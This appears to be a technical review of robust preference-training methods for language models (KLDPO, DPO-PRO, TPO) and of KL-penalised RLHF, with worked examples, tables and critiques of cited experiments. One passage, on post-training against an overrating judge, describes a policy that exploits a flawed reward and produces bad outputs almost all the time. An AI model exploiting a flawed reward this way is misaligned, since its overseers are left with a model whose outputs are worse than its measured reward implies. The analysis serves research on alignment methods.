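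But a model that had learned less from the labels would also produce a flatter curve. In the two-answer example, raising β from 1 to 2.07 in plain DPO gave exactly the same policy as a KL set of radius 0.1. Xu and colleagues kept β at 0.1 in all their emotion runs, so their results can't separate the effect of the ambiguity set from the effect of a stronger pull towards the reference. A sweep over β for plain DPO would have separated them with little extra work.

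The second experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores a response on 19 objectives, such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues labelled pairs of responses from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using an equal mix of two objectives, trained the model on those labels, and tested it on five objectives, most of them outside the mix. They did this for three mixes. In each case, KLDPO and its Wasserstein counterpart WDPO beat DPO on all five objectives, including those used to label the training data.

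This is a good result but an odd one for a robust method, which should do somewhat worse on the training distribution and better elsewhere. An improvement everywhere suggests that the robust runs were better optimised, or that the objectives all reward the same general quality. Xu and colleagues again report an advantage for KLDPO in a follow-up that used similar mixes and varied the weights of the two objectives at test time, now with temperatures of 1 and 5. At those temperatures the adversary's weights are almost equal, so I would look for another cause, such as variation between runs. The paper's checklist marks the question about error bars as not applicable.

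### What the leaderboard results measure

For the third experiment, Xu and colleagues had instruction-tuned Llama models of three sizes write ten responses to each prompt. They paired the response that ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest, trained on these pairs, and then tested the trained models on the six capability tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard. IFEval checks whether a response obeys instructions that a program can verify, MATH contains competition problems, and MuSR tests reasoning over long stories such as murder mysteries. BBH covers mixed reasoning, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro covers general knowledge.

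*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) reports results that help to interpret these. It uses ordinary DPO as a baseline for its robust method, with the same three Llama models, ArmoRM labels and six tests. The table gives all scores in percent.

| Model and training | IFEval | MATH | MuSR | BBH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO (Xu and colleagues) | 48 | 8 | 35 | 35 | 27 | 17 |
| 1B, KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 56 | 8 | 32 | 36 | 26 | 18 |
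| 1B, DPO (Jian and Yang) | 51.3 | 8.1 | 31.6 | 35.6 | 23.2 | 20.0 |
| 3B, DPO (Xu and colleagues) | 55 | 8 | 36 | 45 | 24 | 30 |
| 3B, KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 74 | 19 | 35 | 46 | 26 | 32 |
| 3B, DPO (Jian and Yang) | 61.5 | 21.4 | 37.5 | 45.2 | 28.0 | 31.2 |
| 8B, DPO (Xu and colleagues) | 62 | 3 | 44 | 50 | 29 | 33 |
| 8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 75 | 22 | 36 | 51 | 31 | 37 |
| 8B, DPO (Jian and Yang) | 75.4 | 19.5 | 38.0 | 51.1 | 30.0 | 36.8 |

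Compared with DPO, KLDPO raised the 8B model's IFEval score from 62 to 75 and its MATH score from 3 to 22, but lowered its MuSR score from 44 to 36. The MATH gain is measured against a weak baseline, since the 8B model solved fewer problems after DPO than the 1B model did. IFEval also fell from 62 to 53 when Xu and colleagues trained the 8B model with DPO for four epochs (passes through the data) instead of two. Ordinary DPO was evidently damaging the model in this set-up. When Jian and Yang used DPO for a single epoch, it gave almost the same 8B scores as KLDPO, including the lower MuSR score.

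The comparison is loose because the two groups used different data and settings. It also doesn't explain why KLDPO's IFEval scores on the smaller models remain 5 and 12 points above Jian and Yang's baseline. Still, most of the 8B improvement seems to come from avoiding damage to the model. KLDPO may do less damage because it stops updating on pairs whose loss is already low, which would keep the policy closer to the instruct model. Measuring KL(policy || reference) for both runs would test this, as would the instruct models' scores before any DPO, which the tables omit.

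None of this is very relevant to preference shift. A competition problem has the same answer for every population, so the leaderboard measures how well a model keeps its skills through preference training. The training pairs are also poorly suited to a KL adversary, because ArmoRM chose every winner by score and no record contains a dissenting opinion that the adversary could upweight.

### Uncertainty about the labels alone

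Dong points out that the shift a method guards against depends on the choice of ambiguity set, not only on its radius. Kim and colleagues place the set around the labels only. They argue that developers control prompt collection and response generation, and that more data reduces the uncertainty about both but doesn't remove disagreement, inconsistency or AI judges' errors in the labels.

The effect of such a set follows from one property of the logistic loss. Take a pair for which a share p of people prefer y₁, and let M be the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. The expected DPO loss is

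−p log σ(M) − (1 − p) log σ(−M),

and it is lowest at M = ln(p/(1 − p)), which for nine to one is ln 9. The loss for a vote against y₁ exceeds the loss for a vote in favour by exactly M, since log σ(M) − log σ(−M) = M. Moving a share δ of the votes to the response that the policy disfavours therefore raises the expected loss by δ|M|. An adversary who can change p by up to δ always does this, so

robust loss = DPO loss + δ|M|.

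Each changed vote raises the loss more when the margin is larger. If p is above one half, the margin that minimises the loss falls from ln(p/(1 − p)) to ln((p − δ)/(1 − p + δ)), or to zero if p − δ is below one half. In the two-answer example, a KL radius of 0.1 let the adversary lower the share for sympathy from 90% to about 74%, which gives the robust policy's ratio of 2.9 to one.

Since M is β times a difference of log-ratios to the reference policy, the extra term δ|M| also pulls the policy towards the reference. Unlike the pull of a KL penalty, this pull doesn't weaken as M approaches zero, so a preference that is too weak has no effect on the policy.

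Kim and colleagues' method, DPO-PRO, uses a chi-squared set, (p̂ − p)² ≤ ρ p(1 − p), where p̂ is the adversary's choice. The adversary can therefore shift p by at most δ = √(ρ p(1 − p)), or less where p̂ would leave the range from 0 to 1. The worst case can go directly into the loss, so the method adds almost no computation and needs no approximation. At ρ = 0.1, a pair with 90% agreement has a δ of 0.095, and the target odds fall from nine to one to about 4.1 to one. A pair with 60% agreement has a δ of 0.155, which is enough to reverse the majority, so the target becomes even odds. Every other pair with less than about 65% agreement also gets a target of even odds.

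DPO-PRO needs an estimate of p for each pair. With only one recorded vote, p is 0 or 1, δ is zero, and the method reduces to plain DPO. A KL set around a finite dataset has the same limitation. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging several votes, querying an AI judge repeatedly, or converting reward-model scores into probabilities. Another option is to replace a label of 1 with 1 − ε, though this treats all pairs as equally doubtful.

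The DPO-PRO experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 preference pairs, with a reward model supplying the true preference probabilities. Training replaced each true probability p with (1 − α)p + α(1 − p). The table gives the share of prompts for which the trained model's response scored higher than the dataset's preferred response. Dr. DPO is an earlier robust variant aimed at noisy pairs.

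| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO scores best at all noise levels on the measures based on reward models, but both rival methods score higher at α = 0.3. DPO-PRO does better at α = 0.6 because it hardly learns from the labels. With that much noise, more labels are wrong than right, and a true split of 90 to 10 becomes 42 to 58. No recorded majority can exceed 60%, which is below the 65% threshold for ρ = 0.1, so the robust loss is lowest when the policy treats every pair as the reference policy does. This is the right response when most labels are wrong, but the method would respond in the same way to accurate labels on which people split 60 to 40.

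In a second test, a model wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme that allocates a limited number of phone calls. An AI judge preferred DPO-PRO's output to the one in the training data 35.3% of the time without noise and 63.9% of the time with noise at α = 0.3. For plain DPO, the rate fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. There is no obvious reason why noise would nearly double a method's success rate, so these figures probably vary a good deal between runs.

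Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply the idea to online training. There the current policy generates the responses that annotators or a reward model compare, so label errors can feed back into the data. They let the adversary shift each label probability by up to ρ, so δ = ρ for every pair, and the robust objective is the ordinary one plus ρβ times the average absolute log-ratio gap.

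The experiment is small, with 12 candidate responses per prompt and a seven-parameter policy. At an error radius of 0.075, the robust policy had a worst-case loss of 0.6932, against 0.6960 for ordinary training. Its loss under the true preferences was slightly higher, at 0.6931 against 0.6923. A policy identical to the reference would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.6931, so the robust policy appears to have barely moved. The average log-ratio gap confirms this, at 0.0025 for the robust policy and 0.49 for the ordinary one. The formula is exact, but the experiment mainly shows that a policy can reduce its worst-case loss by learning almost nothing from the preference data.

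Jian and Yang deal with the common case of one vote per pair. A KL set is no use here, because reversing a recorded label makes the KL divergence infinite. They instead use a Wasserstein set that assigns a fixed distance to each reversed label, so the adversary may reverse a share ρ of the probability. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) explain more generally in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that KL compares two distributions outcome by outcome, whereas a transport distance stays finite and informative even when they have no outcomes in common.

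With p = 1 and δ = ρ, the target margin is ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is about 4.6 at ρ = 0.01, 2.9 at ρ = 0.05 and 2.2 at ρ = 0.1. The last value is the same as if one person in ten had voted the other way. Plain DPO has no finite target for a pair with one vote, because a larger margin always lowers the loss, but even a small allowance for reversed labels makes the target finite.

### Uncertainty about prompts and groups

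Users may also differ from annotators in what they ask. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, aim to protect models against a change of prompts. They measure distance by total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example with four losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 2.3, a radius of 0.25 lets the adversary move all the weight from the easiest pair to the hardest, which raises the expected loss from 0.85 to 1.40. Unlike a KL tilt, a total-variation adversary can remove records completely, starting with the easiest.

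The method covers both RLHF and DPO, but what the adversary can reweight differs between stages. In reward model training and DPO, it reweights complete records in each batch, so a prompt's weight can't change separately from that of its responses and label. In the RL stage, it reweights only prompts, because the policy generates new responses.

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons, starting from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Average accuracy was 72.3% with ordinary training and 72.9% with a radius of 0.2, a difference within the variation across five runs. Accuracy on reasoning prompts rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, but accuracy on difficult chat prompts fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. The average dropped to 61.0% at a radius of 0.4 and to 46.4%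 at 1.0, where all the weight goes to the hardest record in each batch.

DPO tolerated much larger radii. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions outside the training data, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at a radius of 0.4. Accuracy on held-out data from the training source also rose steadily, from 60.9% to 64.5% at a radius of 1.0. As with the ArmoRM results, an improvement on the training distribution is unexpected for an adversarial objective. It suggests that concentrating on hard pairs helped DPO for some reason unrelated to distribution shift.

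If the developers know which group each record comes from, the adversary can reweight whole groups instead of single records. For example, if the annotators come from several countries, the adversary chooses the worst-case share for each country. It then can't concentrate weight on a few unusual records, but it also can't represent a change within a group. Jian and Yang's TPO combines a group-level set with sets for prompts and labels, each with its own radius. Unused radius at one level can't be used for a larger change at another, and a limit on each pair's label probability prevents the concentrated label reversal that a joint KL set allows. TPO keeps the responses fixed because they are given by the dataset.

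All three sets use transport distances, and the one for group shares reduces to total variation. For prompts, the adversary shifts the numerical representation of the text, with a penalty that grows with the square of the shift. Each training step searches for a harmful shift of every prompt, then raises the weights of groups with high losses, then updates the policy. The label set adds its penalty on large margins throughout.

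Jian and Yang used the same emotion data to build a test with six groups of records, and measured how often the model ranked two responses correctly. The figures below are average accuracies for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model.

| Training | Changed preferences | All shifts combined |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.9% | 82.6% |
| WDPO | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| TPO, group set only | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| TPO, label set only | 83.3% | 83.2% |
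| TPO, prompt set only | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| TPO, all three | 85.4% | 85.3% |

The full method scored highest, but the gains from its parts don't match the shifts they are meant for. When only the preferences changed, the label set improved on DPO by 0.4 points and the prompt set by 2.1. WDPO beat DPO here, but on Llama-3.2-1B under the combined shift it scored 86.7% to DPO's 87.4%. Jian and Yang did not include KLDPO in this comparison.

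## The same formula inside RLHF and DPO

The adversary's calculation carries over almost unchanged to the responses to a single prompt. Put the reward r(x, y) in the place of the loss, the reference policy in the place of P₀ and β in the place of τ. The expression that gave the adversary's highest payoff at a fixed price then gives the best result that RLHF can reach:

largest over π of { E_π[r] − β KL(π || π_ref) }  =  β log E_ref[exp(r/β)],

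where E_ref is the average over responses from the reference policy. The policy that reaches this value is the tilt π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), from which DPO starts, and Z(x) is the average inside the logarithm.

### Reward minus penalty

The identity that proved the adversary's tilt optimal also proves this result. For any policy π it reads

E_π[r] − β KL(π || π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*).

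Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π*. Dymetman (2026) derives the result this way in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, using only algebra and the fact that KL divergence is never negative. The average E_ref[exp(r/β)] must be finite, which it always is if the reward has an upper bound.

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the exponentials of the rewards are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.50, 1.09 and 2.01, which add up to 3.60. Dividing by this sum gives the new policy's probabilities, about 0.14, 0.30 and 0.56. Its average reward is 1.98 and its divergence from the reference is 0.70 nats, so reward minus penalty is 1.28, which equals ln 3.60.

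Two simpler policies fall short of the optimum of 1.28. The reference has an average reward of 0.70 and no divergence, so it scores 0.70. A policy that always gives the third response has a reward of 3, but its divergence from the reference is ln 10, or 2.30, which also leaves 0.70. By the identity above, each policy's shortfall is β times its divergence from π*. RLHF is therefore equivalent to minimising KL(π || π*).

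Dymetman traces the exponential solution to work on control by Todorov and by Kappen in the 2000s, and writes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. The solution also has a Bayesian reading, in which the reference is the prior and exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes this reading and adds that many practical RL algorithms only approximate the objective behind it.

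Ziegler and colleagues measured how far one such algorithm fell short of the optimal policy, using a known reward function for positive sentiment. To estimate the optimal policy's reward at each KL divergence, they sampled many continuations from the reference policy and reweighted them by exp(r/β). After two million training episodes, the reward of their trained policies was still well below this estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap.

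### The two problems side by side

| | KL ambiguity set around the data | KL penalty in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | P₀, the distribution of recorded comparisons | π_ref, the reference model's distribution over responses |
| Score in the exponent | Loss of the current policy on a comparison | Reward of a response |
| Who chooses the distribution | An imagined adversary | The learner |
| What the choice maximises | The learner's loss | The learner's reward |
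| A lower coefficient means | A stronger adversary and a more cautious policy | A policy freer to pursue the reward |
| Fixed during training | P₀, and either ρ or τ | π_ref and r, and usually β |
| Use of the tilt | Sets the weights of the training examples | Is the policy that developers want to deploy |

In RLHF, the reward model and the reference policy determine the tilted policy π*, so it stays fixed and training only has to approach it. In DRO, the adversary's tilt depends on the current policy's losses, so it changes with every update. DRO also has an outer problem, finding the policy with the lowest worst-case loss, while the RLHF formula already gives the optimal policy.

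The two calculations also differ greatly in size. A KL adversary working on a batch of 128 comparisons needs only 128 exponentials and their sum, which takes a line of code. In Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task, a response had 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so Z(x) is a sum over roughly 10¹¹³ sequences. That sum is too large to compute directly, so RLHF uses reinforcement learning to tilt the policy, and DPO cancels Z(x).

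### The learner's tilt is optimistic

The most important difference is that RLHF maximises the average reward, while the adversary in robust optimisation minimises it. Among all policies within 0.70 nats of the reference in the example, the highest average reward is 1.98. An adversary with the same radius could bring the average down to zero by putting all the probability on the first response, at a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. RLHF finds the highest average, which does not show how low the average could fall.

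The same contrast appears when the KL coefficient is fixed at 1. An adversary that minimises expected reward plus KL divergence from the reference does best by tilting the reference by exp(−r), which gives a total of −log E_ref[exp(−r)], or 0.43. The reference's average reward of 0.70 lies between this and the learner's 1.28. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive both signs of the formula for a reward that is itself uncertain. Uncertainty inflates the reward when the signs are plus and deflates it when they are minus. They also point out that the policy's and adversary's coefficients have distinct roles and need not be equal, although they set them equal for simplicity.

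DRO has a counterpart that uses the best distribution in the set instead of the worst. Kuhn and colleagues call it optimistic and connect it with upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which try options whose value might turn out to be high. RLHF has the same form, but the language model actually samples its responses from the favourable distribution, whereas optimistic DRO only assumes that the world follows it. The average of 1.98 is therefore correct if the rewards are right.

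When the rewards are wrong, the tilted policy can be much worse than the reference. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that rarely produces bad outputs and a judge that overrates them. Suppose bad outputs have a total probability of 1% under the reference and a true reward of −1, but the judge gives them +1, and all other outputs have a reward of 0 under both. The judge's mean squared error on samples from the reference is only 0.04. Yet the tilted policy produces bad outputs 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the formula gives a value of 0.54, but the policy's true average reward is close to −1, compared with −0.01 for the reference.

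A higher β would have limited the damage, but it would not have corrected the judge. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about KL limits in general, which shrink the set of policies but still maximise the flawed reward. The penalty can validly be interpreted as protection against a worst case, but one in which an adversary changes the rewards rather than the responses.

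### The claim that DPO is already DRO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, argue that DPO has distributional robustness built in. They are concerned with what they call pointwise noise, meaning irrelevant or incoherent text in the data used for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the reference policy unreliable. Their starting point is the constrained form of RLHF:

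maximise over π the average E_π[r], subject to KL(π || π_ref) ≤ ρ.

The KL-penalised RLHF objective has the same exponentially tilted solution, with β as the multiplier on the KL constraint. Solving that formula for the reward gives DPO's implicit reward. Wu and colleagues describe the objective as expected reward under the worst-case noise distribution in an ambiguity set, and conclude that DPO is implicitly a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

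The algebra is right, but the description doesn't fit it. The problem contains a single optimisation, which selects the policy with the highest reward in the set, and it includes no search for a distribution that would hurt the learner. In an appendix comparing the two frameworks, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the maximisation in DPO aims for maximal reward. They argue that the criterion in DRO is traditionally a loss but varies between applications, and they treat fitting the reward model as the missing minimisation.

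The claim still fails despite this reply. In DRO, the adversary raises the same quantity that the learner lowers. RLHF first trains the reward model to minimise prediction error on the comparisons, then trains the policy to maximise the reward. These two steps have different objectives, and neither is optimised against the other.

A robust method such as KLDPO minimises τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ)], which, up to the constant τρ, is an upper bound on the expected loss under every distribution in the ambiguity set. The corresponding quantity for the policy is β log Z(x), which cancels when DPO subtracts one reward from the other. DPO therefore would not be minimising a worst case even if β log Z(x) measured one.

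### The ball as a search region

Much of the argument still holds if we treat the KL ball around the reference policy as the region that training searches for a policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the constrained and penalised forms of RLHF are equivalent. A policy that is optimal for some penalty coefficient is also optimal for some KL radius, and the reverse holds if the coefficient may be infinite. The proof assumes that the policy can take any form, so the equivalence may not hold for a neural network.

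On this reading, Wu and colleagues' account makes sense. Noise has corrupted the reference, a better policy lies some distance away, and the comparisons show which direction to look. A noisier reference requires a larger region. This resembles robust statistics, where the data are contaminated and the statistician looks for a more plausible distribution nearby. Kuhn and colleagues note that optimistic DRO reproduces many estimators from that field, so "optimistic DRO" would be a more accurate name for what Wu and colleagues describe.

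In both frameworks, the less we trust the distribution at the centre of the KL ball, the larger the ball should be. A larger ambiguity set makes a robust policy more cautious, whereas a larger search region in RLHF or DPO lets the policy move further from the reference. If that region has no limit, the optimal policy always produces the response with the highest reward.

The advice about β is also opposite. In the example of the stressed employee, a KL set of radius 0.1 around the annotators' preferences had the same effect as raising β from 1 to 2.07, whereas Wu and colleagues recommend lowering β when the reference is poor. Both can be right because they address different doubts. Raising β makes the policy learn less from labels that may not represent the users, while lowering it lets the policy move further from a bad reference. A developer who has both doubts can't address them both by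 changing β in one direction.

Limiting the divergence on each prompt would usually require a different β for each one, since rewards are more spread out on some prompts than on others. DPO uses the same β throughout, which matches a limit on the average divergence over prompts. At β = 1, the divergence on the three-response prompt is 0.70 nats, but it would be only about 0.004 nats if the rewards were 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

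### How β depends on the radius

Wu and colleagues connect the coefficient with the radius through

β = √( variance of r under π_ref / (2ρ) ).

Wu and colleagues cite a lemma from *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Faury, Tanielian and colleagues, 2019), a paper about systems that learn from logs of earlier decisions, such as which advertisement to show. That paper has an actual adversary, which gives more weight to high-loss records in the log. For a small radius, the lemma approximates the adversary's temperature as τ = √(variance/(2ρ)). The lemma can also be applied to the policy, because the same expansion works for losses and rewards. But Wu and colleagues write the result as an equality, although Faury and colleagues present it as an approximation.

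In the three-response example, the variance of the reward under the reference is 0.81. With a radius of 0.70, the relation gives a β of about 0.76, although the true value is 1. Training with a β of 0.76 would give a divergence of 1.15 nats, about 65% above the radius. The table compares the relation's β with the true value at other radii.

| True β | Policy | KL from reference (nats) | Average reward | Reward minus penalty | β from the square-root relation |
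|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 0.31, 0.41, 0.28 | 0.15 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.14, 0.30, 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.98 | 1.28 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.01, 0.07, 0.92 | 1.88 | 2.83 | 1.89 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 2.29 | 3.00 | 2.42 | 0.42 |

For most of the table the relation gives too low a value, because the rewards are skewed by one rare response that is much better than the others. At the smallest β it gives too high a value. The divergence can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, so the relation never gives less than 0.42 for a radius the policy can reach, while the true β goes to zero as the radius approaches that limit. The relation would be exact at every radius if the rewards under the reference followed a normal distribution.

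Even without the approximation, the divergence of π* grows whenever β falls, for a fixed reward and reference, unless all the responses have the same reward. A smaller β therefore corresponds to a larger search region. The formula doesn't determine how large the radius should be. The idea that a noisy reference needs a larger radius is a separate assumption, and noise also changes the variance in the numerator.

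Wu and colleagues provide some evidence that the size of the region matters more than its shape. They trained DPO with several divergences on Anthropic's HH dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. At β = 0.1, the KL version won 54.4% of the comparisons and the α-divergence version (α = 0.7) won 41.2%. After they tuned β separately for each divergence, KL won 55.4% and the α-divergence won 58.5%. The best β was 0.15 for KL and one millionth for the α-divergence, so one can infer little about the region's size from β without knowing the divergence.

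### Experiments with noisy reference models

To test the effect of a poor reference model, Wu and colleagues added noise to the fine-tuning stage and left the DPO comparisons unchanged. Their first test used IMDB film reviews, with GPT-2-large as the language model and a sentiment classifier that provided the true reward. They sampled good fine-tuning data from a fine-tuned GPT-2-large and bad data from the original model, then mixed the two in different proportions.

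At β = 0.1, the model fine-tuned on clean data did much better than the one fine-tuned on noisy data, although their rewards converged once the policies were more than about 10 nats from their references. Because the two references differ, being 10 nats from each doesn't imply the same policy. When all the fine-tuning data were bad, models trained with β = 0.01 outperformed those trained with β = 0.1.

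In the second test, on the HH dataset, Wu and colleagues replaced the preferred response with the rejected one in a chosen share of the fine-tuning examples. The β with the highest win rate fell as this share rose. Both tests support the advice to use a weaker penalty when the reference is worse.

They are much weaker evidence for an adversary, because the same result follows from the search-region reading. If a worse reference gives the three responses probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, the policy has to move 1.66 nats from it, instead of 0.70, to reach the earlier average reward of 1.98. That greater distance requires a β of 0.61 instead of 1, and the calculation involves no adversary.

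The noisy model was also both the reference and the starting point of training in these experiments. A smaller β might have helped because the reference was bad, or because a weak starting model needed larger changes within a limited number of steps. Training from the noisy model with the clean one as the reference, and vice versa, would separate these effects.

A sharper test of the DRO claim is whether a small β also protects against errors elsewhere in the data. Wu and colleagues tested this by reversing 40% of the preference labels. Lowering β did not restore the performance reached with clean labels, and they introduced a separate pairwise loss, Dr. DPO, for that problem. This result would be expected if β only controls how far the policy may move, since reversed labels push it in the wrong direction.

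### A fixed β or a fixed divergence

Ziegler and colleagues used both approaches. For their summarisation tasks they fixed β, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the tasks with human judgements of style they set a target divergence, 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description, and let a controller adjust β:

β_new = β × (1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2.

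β rises when the policy has drifted too far from the reference and falls when it is too close. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes adjusting β to meet a target as a frequent practice in RLHF.

For a fixed reward and a fully trained policy, fixing β and fixing a target divergence give the same set of solutions. In the example, a target of 0.70 nats leads to β = 1. The two approaches differ when the rewards change. If a new reward model doubles every score, a fixed β of 1 gives the policy that β = 0.5 gave before, with 92% of the probability on the best response and a divergence of 1.88 nats. A controller that holds the divergence at 0.70 nats would raise β to 2 and leave the policy unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during their online runs and rescaled its output to mean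 zero and variance one to keep the scale steady.

A KL target has its own drawback when the rewards carry little information. Suppose the three rewards are 0, 0.01 and 0.03. At a fixed β of 1, the policy hardly moves, which is reasonable when the responses are almost equally good. A controller with a target of 0.70 nats would cut β to 0.01 and produce the same policy as rewards of 0, 1 and 3 would at a β of 1. If the differences are only noise in the reward model, this large change in the policy doesn't improve its responses.

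The case for fixing the radius is stronger for an adversary, because uncertainty about the population doesn't shrink when the losses do. Faury and colleagues compared fixing the radius with fixing the temperature on four datasets. For the fixed radius, they used the square-root relation to update the adversary's temperature during training. This version had a lower average error on all four datasets, with the largest gain on a set of news topics, where wrong labels per item fell from 0.922 to 0.783.

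For the policy, a fixed KL coefficient β is easier to justify if the reward scale is meaningful. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward gap of ln 9 corresponds to a nine-to-one preference, and a fixed β lets the policy move further for strong preferences than for weak ones. Rescaling the reward model's output removes that meaning, and a KL target is then a more stable setting than β. Standard DPO lets the user set only β, not the final KL. In Wu and colleagues' HH run with 40% reversed labels, DPO at β = 0.1 ended 8.3 nats from its reference.

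## The KL penalty as protection against errors in the reward

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward, so its KL penalty can't be a worst case over responses. It is, however, exactly a worst case over rewards. Suppose an adversary sees the policy and may then lower the reward of each response y by an amount D(y), or raise it by making D(y) negative, as long as

E_ref[exp(D/β)] ≤ 1.

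The most that this adversary can take from the policy's average reward is β KL(π || π_ref). The RLHF objective is therefore the average reward that remains after the worst permitted change:

E_π[r] − β KL(π || π_ref)  =  smallest E_π[r − D] among all D with E_ref[exp(D/β)] ≤ 1.

Here the adversary chooses the scores for a fixed distribution (the policy), unlike in a KL ambiguity set, where it chooses the distribution and the losses stay fixed.

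### The worst change to the rewards

The proof uses the identity that gave the optimal RLHF policy, with D in the place of the reward:

E_π[D] − β KL(π || π_ref) = β log E_ref[exp(D/β)] − β KL(π || π_D),

where π_D is the reference policy tilted by exp(D/β). The constraint keeps the first term on the right at or below zero, and the second is never positive, so E_π[D] can't exceed β KL(π || π_ref). To reach that value, the adversary must use the whole allowance and make π_D equal to the policy itself. This gives

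D(y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

which is DPO's implicit reward. The number that DPO compares between winner and loser is also the most damaging change that the adversary could make to the reward of each response. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026), which trains on rankings from several automatic checkers, adds a caution that applies here too: the implicit reward changes with the policy during training, so it is not a fixed target.

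In the token-level version of RLHF that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, the program subtracts β times the difference between the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities at every token, and usually adds the reward model's score at the end of the response. For a sampled response, these terms sum to its reward after the adversary's worst change.

The table shows that change for the three-response example at β = 1.

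| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Policy probability | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Worst change D | −1.28 | −0.28 | 1.72 |
| Reward after the change | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The adversary lowers the reward of the third response, whose probability rose most in training, and has to raise the rewards of the other two to stay within the constraint. Every response then has a reward of 1.28, which is also the value of reward minus penalty, so shifting probability from one response to another would not change the policy's average reward. This is a known property of equilibrium in game theory, where a player who randomises must expect the same payoff from every option in use.

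The example also shows why randomising helps. If the policy always gave the third response, the adversary could raise the rewards of the other two without limit, since the policy never gives them, and lower the third's reward by almost ln 10, or 2.30, leaving little more than 0.70. The reference policy also guarantees an average reward of 0.70, because no permitted change can lower its average. The optimal policy lets the adversary lower its average reward somewhat in return for a higher average before any change.

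### How the result developed

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, set up the game for a single decision. Their agent maximises expected utility minus a KL penalty for departing from a prior policy, and they showed that this is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary who imposes costs. These costs have no fixed limit, but the adversary incurs a penalty of E_ref[exp(cost/β)] for imposing them, in the notation used here (Ortega and Lee write the KL penalty coefficient as 1/β). The worst costs are β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, β log β, which comes from the scale of the adversary's penalty and vanishes at β = 1. Ortega and Lee also proved the indifference result and applied the method to other penalties. Without a KL penalty, the adversary can't change anything, and a policy that always picks the best option is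 optimal.

The next papers dealt with sequences of decisions and with maximum-entropy RL, which rewards a policy for being random instead of penalising it for moving away from a reference policy. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) described an explicit set of rewards that the entropy bonus protects against. They also proved a form of robustness to changes in the environment's behaviour, but only for a policy trained on a modified, more pessimistic reward.

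An earlier version of that work, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), contains a converse. For any collection of rewards, there is a single reward for which maximum-entropy RL produces a policy with the best worst case over the collection. Protecting against a particular set of rewards therefore meant changing the reward itself. In the proof, the single reward is the logarithm of the robust policy, so one has to solve the robust problem before writing down the reward. Eysenbach and Levine later tested an approximation on ten small problems, each with five actions and five possible rewards. It achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward on average, compared with 60% for choosing at random.

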